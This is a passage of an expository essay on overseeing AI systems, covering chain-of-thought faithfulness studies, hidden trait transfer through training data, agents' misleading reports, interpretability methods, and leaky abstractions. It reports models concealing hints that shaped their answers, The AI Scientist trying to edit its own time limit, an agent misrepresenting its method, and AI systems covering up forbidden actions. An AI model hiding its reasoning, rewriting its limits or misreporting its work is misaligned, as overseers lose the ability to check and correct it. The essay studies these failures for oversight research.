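*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known results, which come from Chen and colleagues (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The incomplete explanations were longer on average than the complete ones, so length and apparent care did not show that an explanation was complete. In another experiment, models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

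Young repeated the main test on 12 models whose weights are public. On 498 questions, hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and larger models did not do clearly better. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
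|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. Their disclosures are therefore more useful to a supervisor for catching cheating than for telling whether a model is simply agreeing with its user.

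Young's rates are much higher than the earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies used different standards for what counts as an acknowledgement. Because the rate depends on how answers are judged, no single percentage can describe how complete a model's explanations are. A second method of judging the same answers, based on keywords and a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate of 98.9% instead of 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

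Many users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. A rough keyword count suggested that models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning but never in its answers, so someone who supervised that model by reading only its answers would not have learned about the hints.

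### Influences that arrive through tools

In these tests the hint came with the question, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using other software, gets much of its information from emails, files and web pages it opens as it works. Gema and colleagues tested whether the source makes a difference. They gave 15 models tasks such as advising on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, along with a clue to the user's political or ethical leanings. The clue came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, and was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model had to infer them.

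Under a stricter standard, a mention was not enough, and the chain of thought had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the person's views. Among answers that followed those views, all 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the views. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

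The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the researchers wrote the tool request themselves instead of letting the model decide to make it. The two models that judged the transcripts disagreed fairly often about individual cases, but both found the same pattern. That pattern is a problem for supervisors, because it suggests that explanations may be least complete in agents, whose actions are hardest to check in other ways.

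### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that people have drawn overly pessimistic conclusions from such results. It suggests treating the chain of thought as scratch paper. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, much as a person can add 2 and 3 without paper, but it may need to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan.

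To test this, METR gave three models mathematics questions that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be decoded, such as an email containing a riddle and an instruction to add 4 to its solution. METR checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of decoding it. Among 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three where the chain of thought plausibly did neither.

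Another model then read the reasoning and judged whether the answer had come from a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where a model had used one, including nearly all those where the model didn't say so in its reasoning. The use of a clue is visible when a model struggles with a problem and then states the right number without working it out.

This is good evidence that explanations can be useful without being complete, but the conditions were favourable. METR used an unusual prompt that made the models rely on the clues, and it acknowledges that the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more. The detector also raised false alarms on 3.8% of honest solutions. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 answers come from a forbidden source. The detector would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 3,800 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 40 would be real, and someone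 would have to look into the rest.

The two sets of results are partly consistent. Leaning towards a user's politics takes little planning, so a model can do it without writing the decision down. But METR found that harder clues appeared more in the reasoning, whereas Gema and colleagues found that views the model had to infer appeared less. The inference may have been too easy to require written reasoning. When 11 of the models only had to identify which side the material pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time.

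A chain of thought that describes a plan to cheat gives a supervisor a strong reason to investigate, but one that describes only honest work is weaker evidence that the work was honest. It is weakest as evidence against influences that a model can act on in a single step. Evidence from the model's internals might help make up for this weakness.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

AI developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. Reading the text first, or filtering it automatically, seems like a reasonable check on what passes between the models.

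Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed how supervising a model through its outputs can fail. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and separators, and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to choose cats, even though this training data included neither the instruction nor any words about animals.

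As with the biased loan decisions discussed earlier, the pattern lies in the whole collection of data, and no single list of numbers is suspicious by itself. The instruction given to the teacher slightly changes which digits it tends to produce. As the student learns to produce the same digits, it also moves towards the teacher's animal preferences.

Nief and colleagues then looked for the conditions that make this happen. The earlier experiments on openly available models used LoRA, a cheap method of training that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

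W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a table of original weights. B and A are two much thinner tables that training fills in, and r, called the rank, sets how thin they are. α is a scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 64,000 together.

In experiments by Nief and colleagues, the trait passed on only at middling ranks, fading when the rank was very low or very high and disappearing when they retrained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the student learns a shortcut that reproduces both the teacher's digits and its preference. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The preference didn't pass on at all for dolphins, or for any animal with Meta's Llama 3.1.

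The effect also depended on the system prompt, a short instruction developers put before every conversation. The students in the table are versions of Qwen trained at rank 32 by a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of replies mentioned wolves.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Replies that mentioned wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | The same | 50.4% |
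| "You are Qwen..." | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | The same | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | "You are Qwen..." | 0.7% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to pass traits between models dependably. A developer who retrains all the weights or changes the prompt will probably avoid accidental transfer. But a test can also miss a trait if it uses only one prompt. A supervisor who examined the last student only under the Qwen prompt would have seen almost no sign of wolves, although the student mentioned them nearly every time under the other prompt.

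The word "artifact" in the paper's title may also be too strong. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers those models.

### Reports that leave out the method

An agent's report on a finished job covers more than a chatbot's reply, because the agent may have opened files, run programs and changed its plan several times. The reader has to trust the report's account of these steps or check the records.

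*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory's tests of agents on its ordinary work. One task used video of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. It produced a tidy file, and the numbers were within the laboratory's limits for a correct answer.

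The researchers checked the agent's steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Suppose, for illustration, that five flies move at 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14 millimetres a second. The average is 10, and so is the third fly's speed. If the next group moves at 6, 7, 10, 18 and 24, the average is 13, but the shortcut still gives 10.

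In another task, the agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The researcher could quickly check the data by graphing the movement of the left and right legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, the agent is analysing the wrong data. But the graph can look right even when every label is on the wrong frame. The programming language Python numbers video frames from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1. An agent that forgets this when moving data between the two will shift every label by one frame, and the program will still run without errors.

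Passi and Singh also recall an early test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for carrying out research. Its developers had set a time limit for experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A report of only the experiments' results would not have included this attempt.

Asking for a full record doesn't always help, because the record can be too long to use. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, which few people would spend to check the names of two cities.

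A supervisor could instead give the agent more detailed instructions, which leave it less room to invent a bad method. But the laboratory ran into difficulties with this too. The scientist ends up doing part of the work, and an agent that succeeds with one expert's careful instructions may fail with a colleague's shorter ones.

Passi and Singh would like developers to let users click on any part of a result and see the steps behind it. They think supervisors need a few well-chosen signals, like the graph of the fly's legs, more than complete logs. They are sceptical about asking an agent to explain itself afterwards, since its account can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Their evidence is a set of cases from one laboratory, so it can't show how often agents take hidden shortcuts. But the people in these cases were experts looking for mistakes, and they still missed the first wrong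 method when they checked the output.

### Whether the supervisor can still judge

The biologists recognised the one-fly shortcut because they knew how to do the analysis themselves. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that oversight depends on this kind of understanding, because without it a person can't detect failures. Reviewing logs helps only if the reader can work out from them what happened. They warn that organisations sometimes add a person to an automated process only to meet a formal requirement, with no real chance to exercise judgement. They note that such problems are neither new nor specific to AI, citing Bainbridge (1983).

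The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, adds that the understanding may not last. People keep a skill by using it, and they lose that practice when an AI system does the job for them. The article gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and raises the question of when the lawyer will lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The problem grows as AI systems improve, because people hand more of the work to them. Spolsky made a similar complaint about programming tools.

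The argument is plausible, but the article offers little direct evidence for it. Its main figure comes from flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots relied on an automated system that was sometimes wrong. They made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to notice the problem. These pilots trusted the system too much; they had not lost their skills. More practice at flying by hand might help a pilot who has forgotten how, but it won't necessarily make a skilled pilot check the instruments.

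Passi and Singh similarly warn that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting mistakes and so stop looking for them.

The loss of skill matters less when work is much easier to check than to do, such as a proof that a computer can verify. For contracts, medical scans or scientific analysis, the article recommends regular practice without the AI system, just as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. It also recommends that rules require supervisors to demonstrate that they can overrule the system, instead of merely being present.

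An employer could measure this by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewer misses. The formula for clean test records applies here too, so a reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors probably misses fewer than 1 in 20 errors of that kind. The figure means little if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, or if the reviewer can tell when the test is happening.

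## Whether looking inside a model brings understanding

A supervisor who can't rely on an AI system's own reports could look inside the system. Intel's engineers found the five bad entries in the Pentium's division table that way, but they knew what the table was supposed to contain. Nobody chose the numbers inside a language model one by one, so anyone who looks inside has to work out what the parts do. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and two researchers tested neuroscience's methods on a machine whose workings they already knew.

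### A microprocessor in place of a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Many neuroscientists believed that they mainly lacked data, and that recording from much more of the brain would show how it processes information. With a chip, Jonas and Kording could get all the data they wanted and check their conclusions.

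Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. A simulator could use this map to calculate the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, but it was too slow for anyone to play them.

Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to a description like this.

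Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by looking at what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Each of those does a small job, such as part of an addition, that some games needed at start-up and others didn't. None is specific to Donkey Kong, though a researcher who saw that disabling one stopped only that game might conclude that it was.

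The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | What it found | How this compares with the real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type, wired in different ways |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that responded strongly to certain levels | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
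| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's activity predicts another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which is correct | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Correct, but it explains little about how the chip computes |

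None of this came close to the student's description, although Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and a perfect recording.

An obvious objection is that brains differ too much from processors. Brain cells are analogue, work in parallel on a huge scale and have far more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording accept that people should generalise with care, but they reply that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and the researchers could change anything in it.

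Jonas and Kording also admit that starting up three games was a poor test of what each part does. If the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition, they might have learned more by disabling transistors. Most of their methods were ones that graduate students learn, and newer ones might do better. It is also a little unfair to expect each method to yield understanding in one step, since a scientist who had found the clock signal would use it to design the next experiment.

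In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) had already used a similar story to argue for theories about mechanisms. Jonas and Kording take much the same view. They note that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it, but they had no good guess.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers who have a language model's weights can record and change everything inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a way to generate good guesses from such recordings.

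Much of a language model consists of neurons, small units that each combine many numbers into one. Single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the neurons using 30 million units called features. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a number that ends in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

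Researchers found that the model worked out "36+59=" by two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because, in training, Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations and learned separately how to do them. The explanation was wrong, like the chains of thought that left out a hint, but it was not necessarily an attempt to deceive.

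The traced routes belong to the replacement model, so they are only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed activations in Claude itself. In one test with no explicit sum, Claude was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

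That is good evidence for one part of the mechanism, but not for the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of what was going on. The replacement model imitates Claude imperfectly and doesn't explain attention, which moves information from one word to another. They warn that if a safety audit using these tools found nothing wrong, this would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

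A replacement model can also match the original model's outputs but compute them differently. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful…* describes a test on a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The same kind of tool turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step shortcuts, because training rewarded it for using few features at a time and the shortcuts used fewer. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary. Changing the original model and watching its output, as in the *Polymer* example, gives some protection against such errors.

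Other researchers give different accounts of how models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that represents numbers on several circles and works out a remainder on each. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

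These accounts may be compatible. The remainder after dividing by 10 is the last digit, which one of Claude's two routes also calculates. Different models may also add in different ways. But if several descriptions fit the same behaviour, researchers need a way to decide which is true of a given model.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) defines a simple algorithm as a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

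Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. A researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then adds c to get the answer. The researcher also thinks that a number h inside the network corresponds to S.

To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 7. In the second sum, S is 9. Replacing S in the first sum with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the researcher is right, copying h from the second run into the first should make the network answer 12.

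If the network instead adds b and c first, h in the second run is 5 + 7 = 12, and copying it into the first run gives 1 + 12 = 13. A single swap therefore distinguishes two kinds of network that no one could tell apart from their answers alone, since both answer 6 to the original question and get every other sum right.

In general, for any two inputs x and x′, the algorithm's answer to x with S taken from x′ must equal the network's answer to x with h taken from x′. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. It reveals more than disabling a part, which is what Jonas and Kording did. If a network fails when h is disabled, h matters, but the failure doesn't show what h stands for.

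Causal abstraction resembles the function R in proofs about processors, which translates hidden states into visible ones. Those proofs require the two levels to keep matching while a program runs normally. Causal abstraction also requires them to match after someone changes a value partway through.

Real networks seldom match a simple algorithm every time, so researchers report the share of swaps that come out as predicted, called the interchange intervention accuracy. If 930 of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 93%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this accuracy as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is, and notes that later methods made such swaps practical in large language models.

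### When the translation does the work

In a real network, the information in S may be spread across hundreds of neurons instead of held in a single number. The researcher then needs a rule, called an alignment map, for translating the neurons' activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if these maps can be as complicated as the researcher likes, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

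The three-digit sum illustrates how this can happen. Suppose each of the 1,000 possible inputs produces its own pattern of activations, and the alignment map is a table that lists every pattern with its input. To set S to 9 in the run on 1 + 2 + 3, the researcher looks up the pattern for some input whose first two digits add up to 9 and whose third is 3, such as 4 + 5 + 3, and puts that pattern into the network. The network outputs 12, as predicted.

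Any network that adds correctly passes this test, even if it adds b and c first or has memorised every answer. The test therefore shows no more than a list of correct answers would.

The usual way to avoid this is to allow only linear maps, which treat each variable as a weighted sum of activations and are too simple to contain a lookup table. But this restriction assumes that models store concepts linearly. If a model stores one in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, while a more complicated map may do the calculation itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated a map to allow.

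Their theorem doesn't undermine every result, because many rest on simple maps. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before they measured what changing them would do, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. Researchers can also test a map on inputs they didn't use to build it. A plain lookup table fails this test because it has no entries for new inputs, but a sufficiently powerful map could learn to add and pass. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs to be combined with an assumption about how models encode information. That assumption would be easiest to defend if the model's parts already stood for recognisable things.

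### Are single neurons readable after all?

For several years, most researchers thought that individual neurons didn't correspond to single concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second networks, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues used, to separate the concepts.

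Two papers challenged that view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January) reported that explanations built from ordinary neurons need no more parts than explanations built from one common kind of learned feature. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October) argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence.

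Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves appeared to have one main function, and another 7% had two related functions. Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things expanded from one thing to related ones as they developed. For example, one responded at first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

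The 90% figure is rough because, as Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on how many weak activations the researchers include and on what counts as one job. But Anthropic published similar results in November using a different measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the author of a Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

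Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

The number of neurons to read is a separate problem. Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any given word. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the paper's figures for sparsity came from one model. In that model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the parts under test made its predictions 2.9% worse. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell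 from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each word.

The connections between readable parts can mislead too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines strong connections that do nothing useful or even make the model worse. Two parts may be strongly connected even though no ordinary text activates both. Someone who read the model like a program would mistake that connection for part of the design. Jonas and Kording knew exactly what every transistor did and how it connected to the rest, but they still couldn't derive a description of the chip from that knowledge. Readable neurons make the first step easier, but researchers still have to work out how millions of them act together.

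testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but returns to the field's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before it appears. A neuron's label comes from the text that researchers have shown the model. It is weaker evidence about what the neuron will do in a situation nobody has tried.

### From complete explanations to working tools

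People can use an incomplete understanding of a model if they know roughly how often that understanding is wrong. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

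Shone and Dunlap also showed what a supervisor can gain by looking inside a model. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it can no longer answer questions on the subject. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a supervisor who saw only the wrong answers would have thought it was gone.

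Large AI companies have moved in this practical direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but it now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

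One reason to look inside models is a growing concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because more of the reasoning goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and its written reasoning may not show this.

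Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into such investigations, but it sees a more urgent need to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations.

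## How far the comparison with computers carries

Monitors that read a model's internal activations are worth the effort only if supervision from outside misses something important. The history of computing gives a reason to think it does. The argument has three premises:

1. Useful interfaces leave out details that sometimes matter.
2. When hidden details caused trouble in computers, people dealt with it by examining the layer below the interface.
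3. People who supervise AI systems often can't examine the layer below.

The comparison implies that interface-only oversight will miss some serious failures. This doesn't make such oversight worthless, just as a smoke alarm that misses one fire in ten is still worth having. The comparison also doesn't imply that people must know a complex system's lowest layers to understand it, since many good programmers couldn't explain how a transistor works.

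Even the modest conclusion also assumes that some serious failures leave no clear sign in the output, as when Spectre leaked secrets from programs whose results were correct. Otherwise, the supervisor would notice every serious failure from the output, even when the detail that caused it was hidden.

### Objections to Spolsky's law

The claim that useful interfaces leave out important details is a cautious version of Spolsky's law, which covers all "non-trivial" abstractions. HackerNoon points out that if someone finds an abstraction that doesn't leak, a defender of the law can call it trivial. If "non-trivial" just means "leaky", the law is true by definition and shows nothing about AI. The term needs a separate meaning, such as "hides a lot of work".

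With that meaning, arbitrary-precision integers may be a counterexample to the law. Processors typically multiply whole numbers of up to 64 bits. Software for arbitrary-precision integers multiplies longer ones by splitting them into pieces and combining the results, much as people do on paper. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that these integers behave exactly the same whatever multiplication the processor offers.

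Software that handles whole numbers of any size lets programmers multiply large numbers as if they were small ones. The results are correct unless the computer runs out of memory, but large numbers take longer. With the method taught in schools, multiplying two numbers of 10 pieces each takes 100 small multiplications, and multiplying two numbers of 1,000 pieces each takes a million. Encryption software often uses such large numbers, so its running time can also reveal a secret.

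An interface can be completely reliable for one purpose and leak for another. 8th Light's *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated* recommends looking for abstractions that programmers can trust completely "for what we ask of them". This standard is more useful than Spolsky's because it requires people to say what they are relying on an abstraction to do.

Jeff Atwood, who writes Coding Horror, accepted that nearly all good abstractions leak and went on using them. One of his examples was a tool that let programmers query a database without writing SQL. The tool's usual way of fetching the 48 latest questions from Stack Overflow took 827 milliseconds. Fetching only their ID numbers took 260 milliseconds, and then fetching the questions by number took 3 milliseconds each, for a total of 404. Atwood still preferred the tool because it made programs easier to write, and he wrote queries by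 hand where measurements showed he needed to.

### A selected sample

Engineers and researchers publish the failures that were expensive or surprising, and nobody writes an incident report when every message arrives. Famous leaks therefore show that serious leaks happen, but not how often.

The list also omits leaks that nobody has noticed. A list of famous leaks compiled in 2015 would not have included Spectre, although processors had been vulnerable to it for years. The published cases could therefore make leaks look either more or less common than they are.

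### Why layers usually work

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains why people can usually ignore lower layers. Many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups.

Simon's example was a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose, for illustration, that a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every hour, while one between rooms halves every two days. If both differences start at 10 degrees, the cubicles differ by 0.04 degrees after eight hours, but the rooms still differ by 8.9. After two weeks, the rooms differ by less than 0.1.

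After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and is affected only by the other rooms' average temperatures in the long run, so someone studying the building can ignore the cubicles.

A good interface works like the single thermometer. The interface fails when a strong connection crosses a boundary that people working at the level above assume separates the parts. Several leaks in computers occurred because supposedly separate parts shared something, such as a cache, a server's processor time or a batch of requests to a language model.

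Near-decomposability is also the best reason to think high-level understanding is possible. Simon noted that it is common in nature, though very few imaginable systems have it. But he added that people might largely fail to observe or understand important systems that lack it. He couldn't say how much of people's understanding comes from the world having layers and how much from their noticing only the parts that do.

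### Twenty layers

A simple model shows how rare leaks can add up. Suppose a task depends on 20 layers, and each has a chance p of leaking in a way that requires someone to know about its internals. If the layers leak independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

The numbers here are made up, since nobody has measured p for a typical layer. The table also shows what happens if the layers aren't independent.

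| Chance that each layer leaks | Share of tasks affected if leaks are independent | If all layers leak on the same tasks | If no two layers leak on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

When layers tend to leak on the same tasks, far fewer tasks may be affected, but the failures in those tasks are worse. If all 20 layers leak at once, a backup in one layer can't make up for a fault in another.

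Most leaks are harmless or easy to see. Suppose a company gives an AI system 10,000 tasks a day, and each task depends on 20 layers that leak independently. Suppose also that only one in 100 of the tasks affected by a leak involves a serious failure with no sign in the output. The company would miss about 18 serious failures a day if each layer leaks in 1% of tasks, and about two if each leaks in 0.1%. Better layers help a great deal, but a heavily used system can still produce some failures that its supervisors don't see.

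These averages matter much less against a deliberate adversary, who may already know where a leak is or can search for one. Even at a leak rate of 0.1% per layer, someone who tries 200 different tasks has about a 98% chance of finding at least one leak, which they can then use repeatedly.

### When people have to look below

Another of Simon's examples shows how much it can help to get information from inside a system. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who can learn only whether the door opens would have to try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time in only about 500 tries.

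But engineers also handle many leaks without looking below the interface. TCP resends a lost packet regardless of why it was lost. When one of several database servers crashes, engineers may do more good by making the system switch quickly to a healthy server than by tracing the cause. Companies with large websites receive many strange error reports from outdated browsers and faulty extensions. They often group the reports and investigate only the common errors, because a rare one could take days to explain.

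These methods work when failures are visible and each one does little damage. They are less useful when one undetected failure could be disastrous, or when wrong output looks right. The claim that people dealt with leaks by going below the interface is therefore too broad, but it holds for many of the leaks that matter most to the argument.

The claim that AI supervisors can't do the same combines two problems. Most customers have no access to a model's internals, which a contract or a law could change fairly quickly. Developers have access but understand only part of what they see, and changing that will take research.

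### Specified processors and trained models

A processor's designers work from a written ISA, so they can compare what the processor does with what it should do. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and no document states the correct output for every input, so the supervisor may not be able to tell whether an odd reply is a fault. The seL4 proof and leakage contracts both needed precise specifications, which don't exist for most of a model's behaviour.

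Training doesn't necessarily produce a system without orderly parts, though. Simon argued that evolution, which also has no designer, tends to produce layered systems because they form faster. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Each has a 1% chance of an interruption while adding a part, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go and finishes only about one attempt in 23,000. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and combines them, so an interruption costs only a few minutes' work. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.)

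Training also improves a model in small steps, and may favour reusable parts for a similar reason. Recent evidence that many neurons have one main function fits this idea. But readable parts can still be strongly connected to one another, and Simon's thermometer works only if the connections between groups are weak.

AI systems are also harder to supervise than faulty hardware. Unlike a rounding error or a worn circuit, which has no goal, a model that developers train to score well may learn to exploit gaps in the scoring, even if nobody intended it to. Its failures could then be concentrated where its supervisors aren't looking, as an adversary's attacks would be, and the calculation that assumes independent layers would understate the risk.

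### Proofs that nobody has to understand

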